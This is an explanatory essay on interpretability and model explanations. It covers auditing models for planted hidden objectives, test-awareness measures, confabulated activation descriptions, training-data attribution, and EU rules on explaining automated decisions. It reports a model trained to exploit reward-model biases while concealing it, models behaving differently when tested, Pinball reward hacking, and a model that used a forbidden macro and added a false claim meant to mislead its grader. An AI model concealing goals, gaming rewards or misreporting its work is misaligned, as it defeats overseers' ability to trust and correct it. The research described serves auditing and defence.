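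Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use. But they argue that these checks don't show that the state is a belief about being tested, since a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The experiment with added activations partly answers this objection, because its two prompts differed in whether they announced a test. However, it mainly shows that the autoencoder can read such a state when researchers add it.

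An auditor may not need to settle this, because even if artificial wording alone makes a model behave better, its test results are still a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. The more practical limit is that the measure works only for comparisons, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. In the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because 50 tokens are a tiny part of a very long response.

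### Searching for a planted objective

The auditors of Claude Opus 4.6 had no known answer to check their findings against. To test whether auditors can uncover a hidden motive, researchers need a model whose motive they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025 for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. In their "auditing game", one group plants a fault in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

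The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and its planted motive concerned reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model's training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate, but one was a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal this. To win, an auditor must discover that the model knows about these preferences and is exploiting them, not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

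Teams of human researchers played the game first, but people are awkward test subjects because they vary in skill and know the answer after playing once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that played the same game many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Agents often fixated on an early theory, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

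Winning in this earlier work depended heavily on access to the training data. Even the interpretability tools helped mainly by leading auditors back to the planted documents. Auditors of a real model may have no such documents to find, because the harmful data may be extremely rare or no particular data may be responsible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore repeated the game without the training data. They trained their autoencoder on general text that contained none of the planted documents, and gave it to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did not know about the earlier experiment. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned "known reward model biases". Anthropic reports that agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even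 when they had other interpretability tools.

The researchers applied the autoencoder just before the model's midpoint because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. A real auditor would lack this guidance. When the researchers used their usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, the descriptions included individual preferences but not the motive behind them. The autoencoder helped agents connect the odd behaviours they had found to a common cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more of these behaviours.

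With a success rate this low, finding a problem is much more informative than finding none. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit detects such objectives 13% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is still about 8.8%. Ten independent clean audits would lower it to about 2.7%, but agents with the same tools will tend to miss the same things, so repeated audits would probably lower it less. At present, this kind of audit can give developers a good reason to hold a model back, but a clean result is very little reason to approve it.

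### Invented details

Invented details like the white jacket are common in the descriptions. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the text the target model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. In one example, the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Some unsupported claims may still be true of the activation, because a correct statement about what the model is planning would not appear in the text either, but this does not explain the invented names.

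The same descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only the description could pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time, and could identify properties such as topic and sentiment with 79% to 86% accuracy. Lek and colleagues then trained new autoencoders on three open models and found that invented content increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of invented content in their Claude autoencoders. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind will solve the problem.

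Šekrst and Geld argue that the test itself is the cause. The reconstruction test gives a high score to text that identifies an activation, whether or not the text explains it correctly. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words might be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false with little effect on the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also finds that a description can pass the reconstruction test without matching what the model is sensitive to.

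There is some evidence that true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing true ones did more damage. The effect was noisy, and false claims close to the topic helped more than unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld's account would predict. All the claims tested were about the text. Nobody has shown the same effect for claims about the model's reasoning, which a safety auditor needs most.

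Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The method also works only for claims the other model can check against the text. For claims about the audited model's reasoning, auditors still have to follow the developers' advice to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

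Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is easiest to follow where auditors need it least. Researchers can check explanations of ordinary behaviour in several ways, but they have no record of the truth for a hidden objective in a real model. This is a serious objection to relying on descriptions alone, but it has less force against the full four-step check, because auditors can still change the suspected state and see what the model does. This test can show that the state influences behaviour, but not whether it is a belief, a representation of the instructions or something else. Knowing that influence is often enough to judge a model. A developer who learns that information about rewards makes a model ignore its users should fix the model, whether or not the state counts as a belief.

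### Whether success on planted faults transfers

The auditing game may also have been easier than a real audit, because training a model on a narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted properties, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

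$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right]$$

The differences revealed the planted property even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers converted the differences into words, those from the baking model yielded terms such as "Culinary". Adding the differences back to the model made it write text that resembled its training data. An AI agent given this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

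Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits, learning to represent a theme all the time because every training example shares it. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the planted property less well. They warn that models trained on a single theme may be poor stand-ins for models that acquire a fault during normal training.

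The model in the auditing game had more varied training than most of these, and the agents with autoencoders never compared it with an earlier version. But Karvonen and colleagues report that a simple strategy also works on models of this kind. It looks at the token where the assistant's reply begins and flags any concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. The descriptions that revealed the hidden motive appeared most often at that token, so the success rate of 12% to 15% may depend partly on such traces. Larger collections of test models don't solve this by themselves. For example, Anthropic's AuditBench contains 56 models, but people planted the hidden behaviours in all of them.

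Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses, mostly from ordinary conversations, and found some prompt edits that changed them and others that did not. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the response. Some agents could also use natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved the predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but included the causal link between them in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the response. The cause of natural behaviour is usually an ordinary-looking part of the prompt, so it is harder to spot than a planted motive, which has nothing to do with the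 conversation.

This is the strongest evidence against relying on descriptions alone to explain why a model acted as it did. It is weaker evidence against the four-step check, because the agents could read activations but could not intervene on them or on the prompt. An auditor could also find causes for all the behaviours by editing the prompt, and would then have little need to look inside the model.

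The autoencoders do better at showing what a model has inferred. Bazzani and Mossing gave the small model Qwen3-8B English essays and asked it to name each writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. Its activations therefore held information about the writer that nobody had planted and that it couldn't reliably report. A lender that used a language model to read applicants' letters might consider such an inference unacceptable, and an autoencoder could reveal it. To find out whether the inference affected any loans, the lender would still have to remove the signs of a foreign language from the letters and see whether the decisions changed.

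## The case for using explanations to debug models and their data

A developer who finds unacceptable behaviour still has to find its cause, because different causes need different repairs. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that researchers should design more explanation methods for this work. They think equipping developers to find errors is wiser than relying on the explanations that companies show to users.

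One proposal divides the field into "blue" and "red" explanations, after computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team looks for ways to break it. Blue explanations are for customers and patients who want to know whether to accept a decision, so they have to be simple. Red explanations are for the people who build and test models, and can be complicated as long as they are faithful and help fix something.

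How researchers should judge an explanation depends on who it is for. Suppose a model detects tumours in X-rays, and a doctor has outlined the tumour in each image. Researchers often rate an explanation highly if it highlights the same area as the doctor. But if the model relies on something else in the image, a faithful explanation will highlight that instead and get a low rating. For a developer, this mismatch may be the most useful thing the explanation could show. Biecek and Samek also object when reviewers demand tests with ordinary users for methods that only developers will see.

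Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to explanations that make a bad model look acceptable, not to those used to find its faults. They add that a readable model can be faulty too, and that a model with only ten parameters can be hard to analyse. The pneumonia case supports them, because the readable model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. But their position paper reports no experiments, so the case for debugging depends on what explanations have helped people find.

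### Where a fault can be

A fault can be in how people collected the data, in the labels, in the training signal (whatever training rewards) or in the model itself. The lender could have any of these:

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Nearly all the past borrowers come from one wealthy city | Collect records from elsewhere |
| Labels | Clerks marked some repaid loans as "defaulted" | Correct the labels |
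| Training signal | Training rewards repayment in the first year, so the model favours people who default in the second | Reward repayment of the whole loan |
| The model itself | A formula that only adds its terms can't learn that missed payments matter less for people whose income has since risen | Change the model's design |

Any of the four could produce the same symptom, such as too many defaults among approved applicants. Accuracy figures would show that something is wrong, but not which repair to make.

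### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used saliency maps to find a fault in data collection in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They studied a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model. Both models recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were very accurate on held-out photographs, including those of horses.

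To make the maps, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's output score and passes it backwards through the model, dividing it among the parts that contributed at each stage, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

where $R_p$ is the share of pixel $p$ and $f(x)$ is the model's score for image $x$.

The map highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier it highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed, because people rarely look through thousands of training images.

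The researchers confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier became much less confident that the photographs showed horses, while the neural network's output hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was reading his questioners' faces, and couldn't answer when he couldn't see them.

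The obvious fix is to remove the tags from the training photographs. The choice of model also mattered, because the neural network was trained on the same photographs and did not rely on the tags. Its earlier training on other images may have helped.

Looking at maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which makes a saliency map for every picture of a class, such as "horse", and groups the maps by similarity. The grouping calculation also produces a list of numbers, and large gaps in that list suggest that the model uses several distinct strategies. A person then looks at examples from each group to identify the strategy.

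The Fisher vector classifier used four strategies for the horse pictures. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The other two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures.

The method also revealed a fault in the neural network. The network accepted only square images, so the developers' software filled in the borders of other pictures. In aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat blue borders as a sign of an aeroplane. When the researchers changed how the software filled the borders, the network's output changed considerably. They had missed this fault when they checked maps for all 20 classes by hand. The photographs and labels were fine, so the fix was to change how the software prepared the images.

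Lapuschkin and colleagues found a fault in the training signal of a network that played the video game Pinball. The network scored better than humans, but saliency maps showed that it ignored the flippers. It moved the ball close to a valuable switch, then nudged the table to roll the ball back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would end the turn after a few hard shoves. Training had rewarded only the score, which this tactic raised effectively. To fix the fault, developers would have to change the game's rules or the reward.

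In each case the map only showed where to look. People still had to recognise what was there, work out why it helped the model, and test their idea.

### Tracing a prediction back to its training data

A saliency map highlights parts of the picture, so it can reveal a visible tag but can't show that four unusual patients in the training data caused a wrong prediction. Developers need training-data attribution to find that cause.

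The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on an example. The gradient is a list of the rates at which the loss rises as each of the model's internal numbers, or parameters, increases. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a small distance against the gradient.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how removing one training example would change the loss on a test example, without retraining the model. They do this in three steps:

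1. Suppose the training example counts very slightly more than before.
2. Calculate how the best parameters would shift in response. The shift depends on the example's gradient, and on how strongly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place.
3. Calculate how this shift would change the loss on the test example.

The result is the influence function:

$$\text{influence} = -\,g_{\text{test}} \cdot \bigl(H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}\bigr)$$

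where $g_{\text{test}}$ and $g_{\text{train}}$ are the trained model's gradients on the test example and the training example. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the test gradient is (2, 1) and the training gradient is (1, 1). The training loss has curvature 4 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. Dividing the training gradient by these curvatures gives (0.25, 1). The dot product with the test gradient is 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 1.5, so the influence is −1.5. The minus sign means giving the example more weight would lower the test loss. If there are 1,000 training examples, removing this one would raise the test loss by about 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.0015.

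The formula assumes that the loss forms a single smooth bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a network that had not finished training, by removing influential examples and training further. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, which is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

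They also showed how the method can expose a fault in data collection. They had records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 American hospitals, and trained a model to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten in the data had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, which left four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data.

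Looking at the model's weights didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when the researchers chose a child the model got wrong and calculated the influence of every training example, they found that each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. A developer who saw this would know to collect more records of children.

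### A simpler method, and a test on wrong labels

The Hessian is a serious obstacle for large models because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that is a trillion entries. Approximations help, but *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that avoids the Hessian entirely.

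Their method, TracIn, follows what happened during training. Each time the model trains on an example, its parameters move a little, and this slightly changes the loss on the test example. TracIn estimates each change and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t} \eta_t\,\bigl(g_{\text{train},\,t} \cdot g_{\text{test},\,t}\bigr)$$

where $g_{\text{train},\,t}$ and $g_{\text{test},\,t}$ are the gradients on the training example and the test example at step $t$. The sum covers only the steps that used this training example. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move at each step.

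Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the test gradient is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) scores 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) = 0.3, so training on it lowered the test loss by about 0.3. Garima and colleagues call such an example a proponent. A training example with gradient (−1, 0) scores 0.1 × (2 × −1 + 1 × 0) = −0.2, so training on it raised the test loss, which makes it an opponent.

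Replaying every step of training would be impractical, so developers apply the formula to a few saved copies of the model (checkpoints). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoints can also affect which labelling errors developers find. In one experiment by Garima and colleagues, an early checkpoint was better for finding mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one was better for finding mislabelled trucks.

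TracIn and influence functions also measure different things, which matters when the data contains duplicates. If a training set has two copies of a misleading record, removing one may change almost nothing, because the model still learns the same thing from the other. An influence function can therefore give both copies a low score. TracIn scores each copy by the changes it caused during training.

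To test whether TracIn could find wrong labels, the researchers used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of objects such as cats and trucks. They changed the labels of 10% of the images, giving each the wrong label to which a trained model gave the highest probability. A new model trained on the changed labels had an accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 93.4% with the original labels. They then measured how much each image influenced the model's loss on that same image. A wrongly labelled image should score highly, because the other images don't support its label and the model has to learn it mostly from that image.

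More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first 20% of TracIn's ranking. Two older methods, influence functions and representer points, ranked less than 50% of them that high. A person checking the first 10,000 images in TracIn's ranking would find more than 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels, compared with about 1,000 in a random sample of the same size.

A developer could also look for wrong labels without attribution, by checking the examples with the highest loss. Koh and Liang compared this method with influence functions on 4,147 training emails, after changing 10% of the "spam" labels, and influence functions did better. But both experiments used errors that the researchers had planted at random, and real errors often follow a pattern. If clerks always mislabel the same kind of loan, the wrong labels will be consistent with each other and stand out less.

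### Attribution for language models

Both methods are now several years old, and language models present new difficulties. Running attribution methods on very large models and datasets takes a lot of engineering, so *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides free software that applies several of them at this scale. Language data is also full of repetition and irrelevant text. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that repetition and irrelevant text consistently make existing methods less accurate, and that counting only the highest-scoring words in each text helps.

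A more basic problem is that attribution usually starts with one response, while a developer usually cares about a general behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that encouraged a user to take violent revenge, in a response that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. When the researchers used ordinary influence functions to find influential training texts and grouped them by topic, the top topics included legal terms, tax relief and cooking. These matched incidental details of the response but had nothing to do with the violence.

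To use Concept Influence, a developer first finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as "evil". The method then replaces the gradient of the test loss in the formula with the gradient of the concept's strength, to find training examples that make the concept stronger or weaker. For the revenge response, the top topics became historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

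Kowal and colleagues also tested two faster approximations. The vector filter runs each training example through the model and measures how strongly the concept appears in the activations. Projection difference does the same, but subtracts the strength of the concept in the response the model would already have given. They timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time | Speed compared with influence functions |
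|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | about 1 |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times faster |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times faster |

To see whether the methods identified the right data, the researchers used four datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. These examples were extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and arithmetic mistakes. Training on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model, and had another model rate how evil its answers were from 0 to 100. Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The vector filter did well when the training data resembled the bad behaviour, but sometimes failed completely on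 the arithmetic mistakes, presumably because they don't resemble evil behaviour.

They also tried real data, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all of it raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best result came from training on only the 5% of the data that the vector filter ranked safest, which gave the same score of 67 for following instructions and an evil score of 0.8. This is a good result for so little data, but the evil scores were very low to begin with. The result also came from the filter, which needs the least compute, and not from Concept Influence, so developers should probably try the filter first and use the slower method when the harmful data may not look harmful.

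Concept Influence generally requires the developer to name the concept first. Kowal and colleagues avoided this with a tiny model that they had trained to give hostile replies when its input contained a secret trigger. They looked for features that appeared only after this training, and used them to find the responsible examples without having to name the trigger. But they had the earlier model for comparison, as well as clean data and data containing the trigger. Developers looking for an unknown fault may have none of these.

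Even with an accurate ranking of documents by influence, developers still have to work out what to remove. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a small model to its training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

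The document scores had mixed common words such as "the", odd words in harmless texts, and toxic passages. The researchers therefore scored individual words, subtracted the influence that the same words had on harmless text, and looked for dense clusters of high scores. Discouraging the model from learning these clusters, which made up about 2% of the words, reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

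Matlin and colleagues conclude that different claims need different evidence. A high score suggests that an example contributed to a behaviour, but it doesn't establish which property of the example mattered or that removing it will help. Even when removing it helps, the developer's explanation may be wrong. They also point out that nobody has shown that the toxicity method beats a toxic-language detector that needs little compute, once the compute used for attribution is included.

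In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) built a simple, readable formula for when a small language model refuses a request, then estimated how each of 200 training examples would change it. Some examples mainly affected parts of the formula they were not meant to affect. Retraining without them improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points compared with training on all the examples. However, the formula was only a rough guide to the model. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 67.3% of one set of harmful requests, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 62.6%.

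In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a text written by a model back to the training passages that influenced it. They train one copy of the model to make the text slightly more likely and another to make it slightly less likely, then look for the training passages on which the two copies differ most. To check the method, they removed the top passages and retrained a small model from scratch. This reduced the model's ability to predict the original text more than removing the passages chosen by three other methods, but they had the resources to test only four texts. On factual texts, an ordinary keyword search was better at finding the single most influential passage.

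### Why Claude answered in Russian

Training-data attribution needs access to the training data and a way to score all of it. Explanations of activations can help developers decide what to look for first. The clearest example is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into written descriptions, to study one such conversation, in which the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggests that the model wasn't simply associating vodka with Russia.

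They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned different languages. In each one, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model began to write in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The autoencoder was therefore probably not mentioning languages at random. The model seemed to have fixated on the idea that the user's native language was not English, based on very weak clues.

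The researchers suspected that the model had learned to do this from training data in which someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn that an English prompt can be followed by a Russian reply, and that small clues in the prompt help to predict when. The researchers later searched the training data and found such pairs.

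The descriptions provided a specific idea to test. Without them, the developers knew only that the model sometimes used the wrong language, which could have had many causes. But the descriptions covered only what the model represented during a conversation. The researchers had to guess the connection to mistranslated data, then search for that data to show that it existed. Finding faulty pairs still doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. The direct test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether it still switched languages.

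A simpler method might also have worked. A language detector could have listed every training example whose prompt and reply were in different languages. Many would have been legitimate, such as translation requests, but a developer who read a sample might well have noticed the faulty ones. The descriptions would be more valuable for a fault that leaves no such obvious pattern in the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two other cases that suggest different faults. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a mathematics problem, although its written working repeatedly reached the correct answer, 24. The team suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, which would be a fault in the labels.

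The other case involved a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, during its training. It was told to complete a programming task without using macros, a kind of shortcut, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it had not. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about whoever would grade the work and meant the line to mislead them. If a grader rewards false claims like this one, the developers have to make the grader check the code itself, because cleaning the training data won't solve the problem.

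## The case for explaining models to people outside the development team

People outside the development team make decisions about a model even though they can't retrain it to fix a fault, as a developer can. In lending, for example, a loan officer decides whether to follow the model's recommendation, a refused applicant decides whether to complain, and a regulator decides whether the lender may keep using the model. The argument for giving them explanations is that they can't make these decisions responsibly without knowing what the model's output depends on.

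The applicant has the most obvious need for an explanation. Suppose the missed payment that led the lender to refuse the loan was really a bank's mistake. The applicant has no reason to get it corrected until the lender tells them that it counted against them. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) advises businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

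### Six roles

"Explain the model" is too vague an instruction, because these people need to know different things. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, describe six roles that people can have in relation to a machine-learning system. One of their examples is a loan application:

| Role | Who they are in the loan case | What they want from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
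| Creators | The lender's developers, or an outside software company | To improve the model |
| Operators | Staff who deal with customers | To enter the right data and pass on the result correctly |
| Executors | Senior staff who set the rules for using the score | To make good decisions |
| Decision subjects | The applicant | To understand the decision, and challenge or change it |
| Data subjects | Past applicants and others whose records trained the model | To know how the lender uses their data |
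| Examiners | Financial regulators and the ombudsman | To check that the system is safe and lawful |

One person can have several roles, and it isn't always obvious who has which. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about the roles in a system that advises doctors. The doctor uses its advice to choose treatments and is responsible for them, but the patient makes the final choice, so both could count as executors. In a bail case, the defendant's lawyers become examiners if they appeal and scrutinise the original decision.

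Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish explanations of particular outputs from transparency, which is information about a model's internal workings and training data. Creators and examiners need both, while executors mostly need explanations of outputs. Only transparency helps past borrowers, because they never see an output and gain nothing from learning why the lender refused somebody else.

### What the lender should tell each person

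The refused applicant earns 40,000 and has one missed payment, which gives a score of 1.0 when the lender requires 1.5. A useful notice might read:

> We refused your loan because of your income (40,000) and the missed payment on your record. We used no other information about you. You would have got the loan if either your income had been 50,000 or you had had no missed payments. If either fact is wrong, you can tell us, and a member of staff will review the decision.

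The notice leaves out the weights in the formula, because the applicant doesn't need them to check the facts or plan another application.

The loan officer needs to know when the score could be misleading. The formula treats a missed payment from last month the same as one from ten years ago, and it doesn't distinguish a permanent salary from a temporary one. An officer who knows this can ask when the payments were missed and whether the salary is permanent. The officer should also know which senior colleague can overrule the score.

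An auditor needs the formula, the threshold, the source of the training records and the results for different groups of applicants. They should also be able to submit invented applications. For example, they could raise the income on the refused application to 50,000 and confirm that the model would have approved it, as the lender promised in the notice. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an auditor who investigates an old decision needs the system to respond as it did at the time. The lender therefore has to keep old versions of the model, which could be very costly if the model changes continuously.

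A past borrower whose record is in the training data needs a different notice:

> We used your loan record, including your income, your missed payments and whether you repaid, to set the weights in our scoring formula. You can ask us to delete this record. Deleting it will not change the formula unless we also recalculate the weights.

The effect of deleting a person's record depends on the kind of model. A neural network stays the same until someone retrains it, but a model that compares each loan applicant with the most similar past borrowers changes as soon as the lender deletes a record. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that people may want to know this before they ask for deletion, and that they may gain a right to request retraining where deletion alone doesn't change the model. Some may also object to the lender using their records to make decisions about other people.

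These needs can conflict. The officer could explain a refusal by showing the applicant three similar borrowers who defaulted, but those borrowers have a right to privacy. The lender may also worry that applicants will game a system they understand too well. This is a bigger problem when a model relies on information that applicants can falsify. An applicant who avoids missing payments to get a better score is doing what the lender wants, but one who learns that a certain job title raises the score may falsely claim to have it. Tomsett and colleagues propose giving each role a different level of access, so that, for instance, only some people could see explanations that reveal past cases.

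### Counterfactuals as grounds to contest a decision

The applicant's notice uses counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the decision. Wachter and colleagues proposed them to help a person understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result. They argued that a company can meet all three aims without explaining the model's internal logic.

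A counterfactual states which facts led to the score and what the score would have been if those facts had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Anyone who can run the model can produce one by changing the inputs and looking at the output. The lender's staff could find the income of 50,000 without knowing the formula, by trying higher and higher incomes until the model approved the loan. A model with millions of internal numbers needs a more efficient search, but the applicant still receives an explanation of one or two sentences.

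Wachter and colleagues base counterfactual explanations on a philosophical account of explaining beliefs. On that account, a fact explains a person's belief when they would stop holding the belief if the fact were false, even if the fact is a terrible reason for it. In their example, "I wouldn't trust you if you weren't a Capricorn" correctly explains the speaker's trust, although star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual about income and a loan decision shows that the model depends on income, but it doesn't show that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay.

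This helps someone who wants to contest a decision, because they hope to find a bad reason for it. The applicant can use the lender's notice in three ways. They can show that a fact is wrong, as with the bank's mistake. They can accept the fact but argue that it shouldn't count, for example if they missed the payment while in hospital. They can also hold the lender to its statement by reapplying with an income of 50,000 and complaining if the lender still refuses.

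Companies often resist explaining their models because they want to protect trade secrets and other people's data, and to stop people from gaming the system. A single counterfactual reveals much less than the full formula, although many together can reveal more. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted companies to give counterfactuals for every automated decision, including approvals and decisions made partly by a person.

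But there are usually several true counterfactuals, and the company chooses which to disclose. If the lender told the applicant only about the income of 50,000, the statement would be accurate, but the applicant would never discover the lender's mistake. Giving several counterfactuals makes this less likely, and also listing every fact about the applicant that the model used is safer still.

### The right to an explanation in European data protection law

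In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that the GDPR does contain such a right.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data a company holds about them. For automated decisions of this kind, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

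The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the data protection authority ordered the company to explain its assessment, the company went to court, arguing that it was protecting a trade secret.

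In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not told CK enough to explain her score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". Its information also suggested that her credit was very good, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. The company provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, accepted this. CK challenged the city's acceptance in a Vienna court, which asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to tell her.

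The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of how an automated decision works and why it had the result it did. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't satisfy the law by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It must show the person which of their data the company used, even if the system is complex. In CK's case, the Vienna court could find it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the Court allowed such counterfactual explanations without requiring them.

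The explanation must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", which in practice makes faithfulness a legal requirement as well as a technical goal. A plausible account of equal weighting is not enough if the real assessment worked differently. The Court held that the company had to explain any such difference to CK.

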